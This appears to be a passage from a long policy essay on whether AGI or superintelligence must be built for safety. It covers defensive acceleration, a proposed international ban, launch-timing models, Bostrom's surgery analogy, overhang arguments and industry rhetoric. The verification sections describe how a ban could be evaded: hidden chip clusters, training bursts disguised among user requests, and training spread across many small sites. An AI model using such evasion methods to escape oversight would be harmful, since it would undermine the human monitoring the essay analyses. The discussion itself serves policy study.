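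AI may also stay at about human level for a long time. In a comment on the statement by Bensinger and colleagues, a critic argues that if this period lasts several years, superintelligence will arrive in a crucially different world. People could use human-level AI to secure software, study alignment or enforce a ban on anything stronger. That would support the claim that AGI is useful, and perhaps that it is necessary, but would not justify building superintelligence.

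### Defensive technology and resilience

Vitalik Buterin would rather improve defences than rely on whoever controls the most powerful AI. He calls his approach d/acc, which *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) expands to "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". "Differentiated" means choosing technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as virus-removing air filters, faster vaccines and software that is hard to break into. Bostrom had recommended something similar, but he also hoped a superintelligence would eventually provide protection. Buterin distrusts plans to save the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained).

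He also thinks that defence has political benefits. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he argues that island powers, which are easier to defend, tend to become open and democratic, while people on the Mongolian steppe learned to conquer or be conquered. The history is more mixed, since Britain and Japan are islands and both built empires by conquest. A better argument comes from the moral rule he defends in *Contra Scott on SURA*, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Installing air filters passes that test and racing to superintelligence fails it, because every country is safer if they all install filters and none is safer if they all race.

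Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They expect very capable AI models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can depend on making every model safe or keeping models away from criminals. They favour many kinds of defence, and say that the most neglected, resilience (society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it), "must become central". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats resilience measures as a complement to controlling what AI can do. For example, a water company could keep its pumps off the internet, watch for intruders, and train its staff to run the pumps by hand if an attack succeeds.

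Resilience works against misuse, accidents and some attacks by misaligned AI, because a backup such as a hand-operated pump is useful whatever caused the failure. It has also begun to attract money. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI".

Kapoor and colleagues also expect institutions to limit how quickly AI changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI decades after its invention. This caution comes partly from failures such as a hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases. But caution restrains hospitals much more than criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval.

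Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. They expect AI to make possible at least one catastrophic technology, perhaps a biological weapon, that is cheap to use and too difficult to defend against. This is a serious objection, but it also counts against relying on AGI for defence, because AGI could not stop a truly unstoppable weapon either. A supporter of AGI has to argue that it could stop some weapons that people and existing AI could not. There may be such weapons, but nobody can say which ones they are.

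As a fallback to defence, Buterin has suggested that governments develop a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI becomes too dangerous, to give defenders time to prepare.

### A ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on developing superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for one. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For comparison, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, since developers could otherwise keep building more capable AI without crossing the threshold. Members could respond to violations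 with sanctions and, as a last resort, by disrupting the offending project.

A ban would cover more dangers than the other alternatives, since an AI that nobody builds cannot escape control, help a terrorist or make its owner a dictator. It would do little about the misuse of existing models. It would also deprive people of some of AI's benefits and give governments new powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

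The draft, dated November 2025, warns that waiting would make it less effective. It aims to halt progress before anyone trains an AI that could automate much of AI research. Once such an AI exists, governments would also have to control how people run AI, which requires more intrusive checks. By September 2026, two American lawmakers said that existing models could already "automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the treaty as drafted would leave one of the most dangerous uses of AI largely uncontrolled.

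Those lawmakers, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced a bill for a national ban that month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill would therefore also ban AGI. It would arguably ban Bengio's guard too, because the definition does not mention autonomy. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

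The bill would also prohibit any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, by the sponsors' own account, existing models have such traits. This is a good objection if the bill is meant to stop only future systems. Casar has since called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, though Reason notes that the original bill never defines the term.

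Some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Casar's reply that letting companies set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry". His reply addresses the case for voluntary limits but not the worry that other countries would continue. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, they might gain perhaps two years before somebody else caught up. Casar and Sanders's bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but it is uncertain whether rivals would join.

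### Checking compliance

Governments can check compliance with a ban because training frontier AI takes thousands of expensive chips, and few companies make them. Under the draft treaty, countries would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, spies and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

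Inspectors would then have to tell whether the chips in a facility were running an existing model or training a new one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores one method, measuring the electric current supplied to a chip. A dishonest operator could hide short bursts of training among ordinary user requests, so a reliable test would have to detect those too.

Secret facilities are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an estimate that outsiders could detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. It acknowledges that the estimate comes from a single analysis and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach the treaty's limit and Aguirre's limit if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

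| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty) | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's example) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |

A cluster just too small to detect might therefore break the treaty's limit in three days. That would not produce superintelligence, since DeepSeek-R1 used four times as much computation and was nowhere near superintelligent. The low limit leaves a margin for error. Aguirre's limit is much easier to enforce at first, but better algorithms would make it less effective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the 10,000 hidden chips could train a system of the same ability in about three and a half months instead of eight years.

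*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, could also make verification much harder. A group could spread 10,000 chips across 625 garages, with 16 in each, without any garage exceeding the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips.

Research is harder to monitor than chips, because someone can test an idea on a small computer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, some of them for finding secret projects. Scher and colleagues find it encouraging that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and that governments could interview them. This advantage will shrink as AI does more of the research, because a secret project would need fewer people who might talk.

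A ban can rely on several imperfect checks. If five independent methods each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret project before it finishes, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. But exposure only helps if somebody stops the project, and *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open what the response would be and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### How long a ban must last

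A permanent ban has to hold every year. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting 10 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 100. A supporter of the necessity claim can therefore argue that a ban postpones the problem and that only a safe superintelligence could prevent an unsafe one for good.

Most advocates of a ban do not want it to last for ever, although *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes the proposed American ban as permanent. A later Congress could still repeal it. Aguirre writes that humanity may eventually choose to build more powerful systems once it understands how to do so safely. The MIRI statement, to which Yudkowsky and Soares contributed, calls for a halt until people can align superintelligence, which could take several generations of researchers.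 Yudkowsky and Soares therefore seem to favour building a safe superintelligence eventually, though they reject the claim that people need to build one now to be safe.

Someone would have to decide when to lift the ban. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not solve alignment unless people first became more intelligent, because today's institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, those institutions also cannot tell when it is safe to end the ban. They might lift it too early because flawed work convinced them, or never lift it.

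Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. A single, internationally monitored project could then develop superintelligence cautiously. Developing it would still involve some risk because the researchers' record would come from weaker AI, but the project would not have to rush to beat a rival.

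## The step from needing AGI to building it sooner

Someone who thinks people will eventually need superintelligence could be satisfied with a single, cautious project. Arguing that people need AGI soon also requires showing that waiting is more dangerous than the mistakes developers would make by hurrying.

A family living on an island with an active volcano risks being killed by it every year they stay. They could leave by boat, but the boat is leaky and might sink. Repairing it for a year would make the crossing safer, but they would spend that year beside the volcano. The volcano is a background risk (also called a state risk), which accumulates for as long as the world stays as it is. The crossing is a transition risk (or step risk), which people face once. For AGI, the background risk could include nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or somebody else's AI. The transition risk is the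 chance that AGI itself causes a catastrophe.

### How long to wait

Let the background risk be d a year, and let AGI launched today carry a transition risk of p0. Safety research reduces that risk at a steady rate, k, so after t years it is p(t) = p0·e^(−kt). Assume that a successful AGI removes the background risk for good. To survive, people have to get through t years of waiting and then the transition, so their chance of survival is:

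S(t) = e^(−dt) × (1 − p(t))

A short extra wait reduces the first factor at a rate of d and increases the second at a rate of kp/(1 − p). At the best date these rates are equal, which gives:

p = d/(k + d)

People should wait until the transition risk has fallen to this level, or launch at once if it is already lower. The wait is (1/k) × ln(p0(k + d)/d) years. The table uses a p0 of 20%, the assumed risk if AGI were launched today, and a k of 5% a year.

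| Background risk a year | Acceptable transition risk | Best wait | Survival with the best wait | Survival if launched now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 46 years | 93.6% | 80% |
| 1% | 17% | 3.6 years | 80.3% | 80% |
| 2.5% | 33% | None | 80% | 80% |

With these numbers, people should launch immediately if the background risk is above 1.25% a year. In the middle row the date hardly matters, since waiting 3.6 years adds only a third of a percentage point to the chance of survival. But a large error about d in either direction lowers that chance substantially. People who launch at once because they believe d is 2.5%, when it is really 0.1%, reduce their chance of survival by almost 14 percentage points. If they make the opposite mistake and wait 46 years, it falls from 80% to 31%, although they would have decades to notice the mistake.

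Binder published a model of this kind in 2021, which Bostrom describes as "minimalist". It has the same condition for the best launch date, but doesn't require safety to improve at a constant rate. If the background risk never falls below some minimum, Binder's model implies that people should eventually launch AGI however dangerous it is, because otherwise something else is certain to kill them. That conclusion holds only if nothing else can make the world safe. The acceptable risk also depends on whose survival counts. If k is 10% and humanity's background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should accept a transition risk of about 1%. A government that puts its own risk of destruction at 1% a year, and cares only about that, would accept 9%.

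When people use the formula to argue for an early date, d should include only the background risk that AGI would remove. Suppose the total background risk is 1% a year, but AGI would prevent only a tenth of it because wars and accidents would continue. Then d is 0.1%, and the best wait is 46 years instead of 3.6.

The other is that nobody knows k. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. With d at 1%, people should launch immediately if k is also 1%, because waiting hardly helps. They should wait about 7 years if k is 20%, but only about 3 if it is 100%, because researchers would then finish most of the work quickly. People can therefore argue for hurrying because they think safety research works very well or because they think it barely works.

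### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses similar mathematics to argue for impatience. He objects to comparisons between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person can decline to play. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years of better health.

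His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He estimates that the average person alive today has 40 years left. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when:

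(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is that high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people choose when AGI arrives. Before AGI, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, the same figure as in the last row of the earlier table. But here it is one person's chance of dying from any cause, mainly ageing and disease, and not the chance that humanity dies out. Humanity would survive a year in which 2.5% of people died, but not an AI that killed everyone. Bostrom's model counts only the years of life that existing people lose in each case.

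His results are sensitive to how much people value the distant future. The table compares his basic model with a version in which each year of life is worth 3% less than the year before.

| AI risk at the start | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait, all years equal | Best wait, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
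| 50% | None | Launch now | Never launch |

In the last row, modestly discounting future years changes the advice from launching immediately to never launching. Most of the 1,400 years then count for almost nothing, so they no longer outweigh a 50% chance of dying soon.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety to improve fastest once researchers have an AGI-ready system to study, so he would often hurry to that point, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Jack Clark of Anthropic writes in *Import AI 445* that critics might compare this plan to catching a falling knife, which is painful to grab too early and useless to grab too late. The plan also requires a developer far enough ahead of its rivals to pause, and Bostrom admits that leads currently last only a few months.

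Bostrom's argument is mainly about ordinary death, so it is much closer to the case for curing disease than to the necessity claim. It would apply even if no other AI threatened anyone. He also leaves out the interests of future generations. At the top of the forum version, he says he had planned to analyse which date would minimise existential risk, but left this for later work that "might never get done". The paper therefore does not show that an early AGI would make humanity more likely to survive.

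### Objections to the surgery

Several critics think that Bostrom's choice to count only existing people determines his conclusion. On the forum, the user habryka argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not consider counting only existing people the correct moral view, only one that might deserve some weight alongside others. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

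In Bostrom's basic model, where the risk that AI kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 8 months and existing people can expect to live about 1,120 more years. Another reader asked what would happen if existing people gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations. They would wait 11 years and could still expect to live about 1,008 more. The risk would fall to about 6%, compared with 19% after 8 months. So even a modest concern for future people removes most of the urgency. But about a quarter of the people alive today would die of ordinary causes during the delay.

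The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer objections that the paper's advice is reckless by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one about existential risk. Bostrom conceded on the forum that people might well quote the paper carelessly. He stated his assumptions openly, including in the title, so the charge seems harsh. But habryka reasonably complained that the paper presents surgery as the right analogy without repeating that this depends on the assumptions.

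Häggström also doubts that the paper reflects what people want. He expects most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents would delay AGI for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren would hurry it for their grandparents' sake. This argument leaves out concern for people not yet born.

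The surgery analogy has a further problem with consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, and a surgeon who goes ahead anyway commits a crime. An AGI developer would be operating on everyone at once, including healthy young people who could easily wait. Häggström thinks a developer should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. When a forum reader raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that his analysis could inform a decision whoever ought to make it. This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but not of acting on it without consent. Bostrom himself shows that no single date suits everyone, since people who are old, ill or poor gain more from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

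Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a slower approach to AGI, but noted that it has been slow so far. In his paper, he suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI. Another objection is that the models treat death as the worst outcome. If a badly built AGI could leave people in permanent servitude, the acceptable risk would be lower.

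### When the background risk is other people's AI

For the necessity claim, the background risk d should include only dangers from AI that a careful developer's AGI would remove, which excludes risks such as heart disease and asteroids. The risk that counts comes mostly from AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

AI developers can affect how dangerous other people's AI is, whereas repairing a boat doesn't make a volcano more likely to erupt. Suppose that when everyone develops AI at a moderate pace, rivals' AI carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. With the same 20% transition risk and 5% rate of improvement, the best plan is to wait about 16 years, which gives an 84% chance of survival. Suppose a careful developer speeds up anyway, to be safe. Its rivals speed up in response and test their systems less, which raises the background risk to 2% a year. Under the formula, the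 best plan is now to launch immediately, which gives an 80% chance of survival. If the developer ignores its own part in raising the risk, it will conclude that it was right to hurry.

An agreement could instead reduce the background risk, d. If d fell from 2% to 0.5%, people would again do best to wait 16 years. The formula alone is not enough to choose between racing and negotiating, because it holds d constant and both policies change it.

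Hurrying can be justified, however, if a rival will finish on a date that nobody can change. Suppose a careless company will launch AGI in three years, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and there is no other danger. A careful developer that could launch now with a 20% risk can reduce that risk to 17% by then, so it should launch just before the rival does. If the careful developer is instead on course to finish in five years, it has to speed up, which is worthwhile as long as rushing keeps its own risk below 40%. This is the strongest case for hurrying, but it justifies only enough speed to finish before the rival.

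Background risk also depends on how capable existing AI is. Gan separates the monthly danger of using a model from the danger of training a more powerful one. A slower pace adds months of danger from use without reducing the danger from training, unless safety researchers use the extra time well. A pause removes the danger from training, but the danger from using existing models continues. Bostrom similarly thinks the world may become more dangerous shortly before AGI, for example because near-AGI systems make new biological weapons possible or start a war. He therefore wants to keep the final pause short. The same risk is also a reason to reach that stage later, since the extra danger begins when those systems arrive.

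A late pause has another drawback if rivals continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind, using scenario figures from the AI Futures Project. In the model, limiting the leader's monthly risk makes its own AI safer but increases the risk to the world. The limit slows the leader mainly near the end, so the rival catches up when both have extremely capable AI. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real country's position, but they suggest that being "slow to berth" may do harm unless the rival slows down too.

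### The overhang argument

Some people favour building AGI early because they think delay would make the transition itself more dangerous, whatever the level of background risk. They argue that chips would keep improving while AI stood still, creating an overhang, which is a gap between the AI that people have built and the AI that their hardware could already support. Suppose the available computing power doubles every year and governments halt AI development for five years. When the halt ends, developers have 32 times as much computing power as when it began. Without the halt, society would have had a year to adapt to each doubling, but now developers can use all five at once.

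Sam Altman made this argument in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He argued that AGI seemed more likely to improve slowly if it came soon, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". He also thought that an early arrival would make it easier for companies to coordinate.

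*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to give the strongest version of this case, though its two writers were not fully convinced by it. At the time, only a handful of companies, all Western, were at the frontier, and most accepted that AI was dangerous, so they might have been able to agree to slow down at the critical moment. The essay also argues that time is worth more once very powerful systems exist, because researchers can experiment on them and governments can see what they need to regulate. It could therefore make sense to give up some time before that stage to gain more time during it.

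In Gan's model of a single developer, computing power quadruples each year, which doubles the speed of research. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at almost everything. Under these assumptions, if the developer pauses for a year at the start of this period and then resumes with the same share of its chips, it makes the same progress in about 11 months. The pause therefore gains 12 months at the beginning and loses about 7 later. This is worse for safety only if the later months are worth almost twice as much for safety as the paused ones. They may be, but the developer would already have very capable models to study during the pause.

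The developer could also avoid the jump. After a year's pause, it could repeat the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the others for safety research. The extra hardware would then make the transition safer. But every leading developer would have to do the same, and a company that feared its rivals would be tempted to use all its chips. An agreement to pause would therefore need rules for how companies restart.

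Critics also questioned whether Altman's argument was sincere, and whether it even supported building AGI sooner. In *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, an online discussion of his statement, one reader observed that companies in 2023 could still greatly increase the computing power they used, so if AGI had arrived then, there would have been plenty of spare hardware for a sudden jump. Altman later sought money to manufacture more AI chips, which would enlarge any such overhang. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* made this contradiction its main criticism of him.

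Events since 2023 give the argument little support. OpenAI and its rivals moved quickly, but this did not use up a fixed stock of hardware, because their success attracted money for more chips. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has made progress much faster since the summer of 2026, progress has not become more gradual either. The frontier companies also face more serious Chinese competition than in 2023, which makes coordination harder. This does not prove that a later start would have been safer, since nobody can observe what would have happened. There has also been no long halt, so nobody has seen how large a jump would follow one.

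Whether a future halt would create an overhang depends on what the halt covers. Bostrom worries about one that stops AI development while chips and algorithms continue to improve, perhaps until people can run dangerous models on ordinary home computers. One reader of his paper replied that a successful pause would stop progress in chips and algorithms too, and the MIRI researchers' draft treaty would restrict research on algorithms. A reader of the essay on short timelines thought hardware would be easier to slow than software, since chip production depends on a fragile supply chain that crosses several countries. A ban on large training runs alone would not prevent an overhang, because chips and algorithms could still improve.

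Growth in computing power would also make a pause harder to maintain. In Gan's model of two countries, a rival that secretly resumes work at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years it needs less than 6, because its computing power has grown even though neither country's AI has improved. The leader then has less time to detect cheating and respond, so both countries must spend more on monitoring. In the main example, the agreement is worth its cost for about 19 months, or almost 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved. Slower growth in computing power would also extend this period.

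## How the claim is used in public argument

People are more likely to encounter the necessity claim in a chief executive's essay or a resignation post than as a formula about launch dates. There, a researcher who fears AI can use it to explain why he still builds AI, and a company can cite it when asking a government for help. Critics of the claim often have these uses in mind.

### What builders use it for

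In November 2026 Amodei used the claim to argue that building AI was morally permissible. He recalled "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and answered that a company that built AI carefully could leave the world safer than if the company had never existed. Nobody can observe the world without that company, so even if AI caused a disaster, a supporter could always reply that a careless company would have caused a worse one. This makes the justification hard to disprove. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI came to seem impossible sets a limit, but Anthropic would decide whether that limit had been reached.

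Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used the research form of the claim on 6 September 2026, when he wrote that people will need more powerful AI to make future AI safe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). But he also called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky, and supported both voluntary slowing and binding rules. So someone can accept the research form without using it to argue for faster AI development.

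The claim probably helps with recruitment too. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of its responsible practices. This shows that a reputation for care attracts staff, but not quite that the necessity claim does. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is a closer example. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) writes that Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, so for a time he seems to have thought it mattered which company he worked for.

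This kind of recruitment affects which views people inside a company hear. Suppose 1,000 researchers fear AI, and 200 of them think that careful people should build it. If only those 200 apply to a careful company, everyone there will accept the claim, even though four out of five researchers who fear AI reject it.

There is no good example from 2025 or 2026 of a company using the claim to attract investment. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 was the obvious place to look, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Anthropic told investors that it must automate AI research or lose to its rivals, which is an argument for racing to protect its business. The passage closest to the necessity claim is about dictatorships. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned of AI-powered surveillance states and promised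 to work with free societies against them. Anthropic also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, a warning unlikely to attract investors.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodies an AI company's risk factors. In the parody, management considers the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission" and adds, "Also, China."

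Requests to governments are easier to document. In June 2026 Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits struggle to rouse while an army cuts down his forest. In September he asked governments to make every frontier company accept outside evaluators, and to help companies in democracies coordinate on pacing where the law makes that difficult. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China. The necessity claim supports this last request especially well, because if careful democracies have to be ahead, slowing China down counts as a safety measure. US Treasury Secretary Bessent used the same reasoning in November when he called for American labs to keep their lead.

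People can also use the claim to make a slowdown look dangerous. Amodei did this in his September warning about authoritarian powers, as did Anthropic and OpenAI in their December statement against slowing research on cryptography. Both statements criticise a policy without portraying its supporters as a menace. The best-known attack that does portray supporters of a slowdown that way came from someone whose argument does not depend on the claim that AGI is needed.

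### Accelerationists

In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that AI could save countless lives and that slowing it down is in effect murder. He meant deaths from causes such as disease, which AI might prevent. He was not arguing that people need AGI to protect them from AI.

Some of Andreessen's allies call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. The movement appeared in 2022, and one of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wants civilisation to keep growing and using more energy. Most of its members consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible, so their support for acceleration doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. Amodei, by contrast, wants careful companies at the front partly because he thinks AI could be dangerous.

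Many accelerationists argue that if AI does turn out to be dangerous, competing AIs in a free market will control the danger better than a government could. This fallback argument resembles the defence form of the claim, and it is where the two camps come closest. But accelerationists trust competition to produce the AIs that will protect people, whereas Amodei thinks commercial competition can make the risks worse and wants laws to restrain it.

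### Extinction as an excuse

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put accelerationists and people who fear extinction in the same movement. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping schools of thought, most of which either hope to transform humanity through technology or give great weight to the far future. They trace these schools to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that talk of extinction and utopia lets rich people justify expensive or harmful projects, AGI above all, and distracts from harms such as biased algorithms and environmental damage.

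Preventing extinction is a powerful justification because even a tiny reduction in the risk can be counted as saving many lives. A project that reduces the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. Including a trillion future people raises the figure to about 100 million. A company that accepts this reasoning can excuse many harms that look trivial by comparison, such as a data centre polluting a town's air.

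But the same calculation counts against the project if it raises the risk by one hundredth of a percentage point instead. Yudkowsky, whom critics often name as a leader of the TESCREAL movement, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Caring about distant generations does not necessarily make people hurry either, since Bostrom's case for an early launch loses most of its urgency once future people count. Gebru and Torres have identified a way people can misuse the fear of extinction, but this fear does not reliably lead people to build AGI.

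Other critics doubt that the movement exists. The writer Ozy Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one, and Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the connection to eugenics, whether a careful developer makes AI safer depends on other facts, such as how long its lead is and whether it can control what it builds.

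### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced in a post on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

In his complaint about Anthropic, he objected to the lead form of the claim. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that companies do keep building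 partly because they fear less responsible competitors and partly because of commercial pressure.

According to The Next Web, Coxon thinks the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure they are under, and that private companies should not be deciding alone to build such powerful AI. He did not say the safety work was fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would lead to cut corners later. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead.

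Coxon's claim is mainly a prediction from incentives, and Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Zarkesh, another former employee, described much the same distrust of rivals, which makes Coxon's account of the atmosphere more believable. The distrust could still be justified, since Anthropic's competitors may be reckless even if the company is paranoid.

Fortune's reporter complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". It's true that "different conditions" is not a policy, but Senator Bernie Sanders soon proposed one. Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, reports that Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill against superintelligence, which he introduced later that month. Sanders argued that the people building AI had themselves admitted it could threaten humanity's future. They often give this fear as a reason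 to let careful companies continue, but Sanders used it as evidence for stopping them.

Thompson had been puzzling over the same conduct when the news broke. He imagined beings in the distant future reading the industry's essays and open letters the way researchers now read an AI's written reasoning. They would see people repeatedly write that they would rather not go on, and then go on. He thought these readers would conclude that the writers were delusional, and "essentially poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". The Next Web is more sympathetic and calls the situation a trap, because each company expects a less worried rival to take over if it stops. That explains why a company might not stop alone, but it doesn't justify neglecting ways to stop together. Some people in the industry are looking for such a way. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies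 signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

### Companies that police themselves

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says but still objects to letting a company shape the rules for its own industry. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. He adds that the company was preparing to sell shares and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

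Karpf concentrates on the proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that supervision works in banking because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the employees around them would eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

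Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself. In the essay Karpf was criticising, Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November Amodei proposed legislation that included audits and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Karpf's narrower charge is that Amodei's proposals all happen to suit Anthropic. A law that requires what Anthropic already does would cost it less than its rivals, but the public could still benefit from that law.

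Whether Anthropic keeps its promises and accepts limits that hurt it is better evidence of its motives than its proposals are. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus suggests that it will host evaluators regardless of what other companies do, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

Karpf also rejects the first step of the necessity argument. He writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies follow money, and regulation changes what makes money. This is a good answer to the view that market competition makes AGI unstoppable, but a weaker one to worries about a foreign government, which may build AGI at a loss.

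### Self-deception

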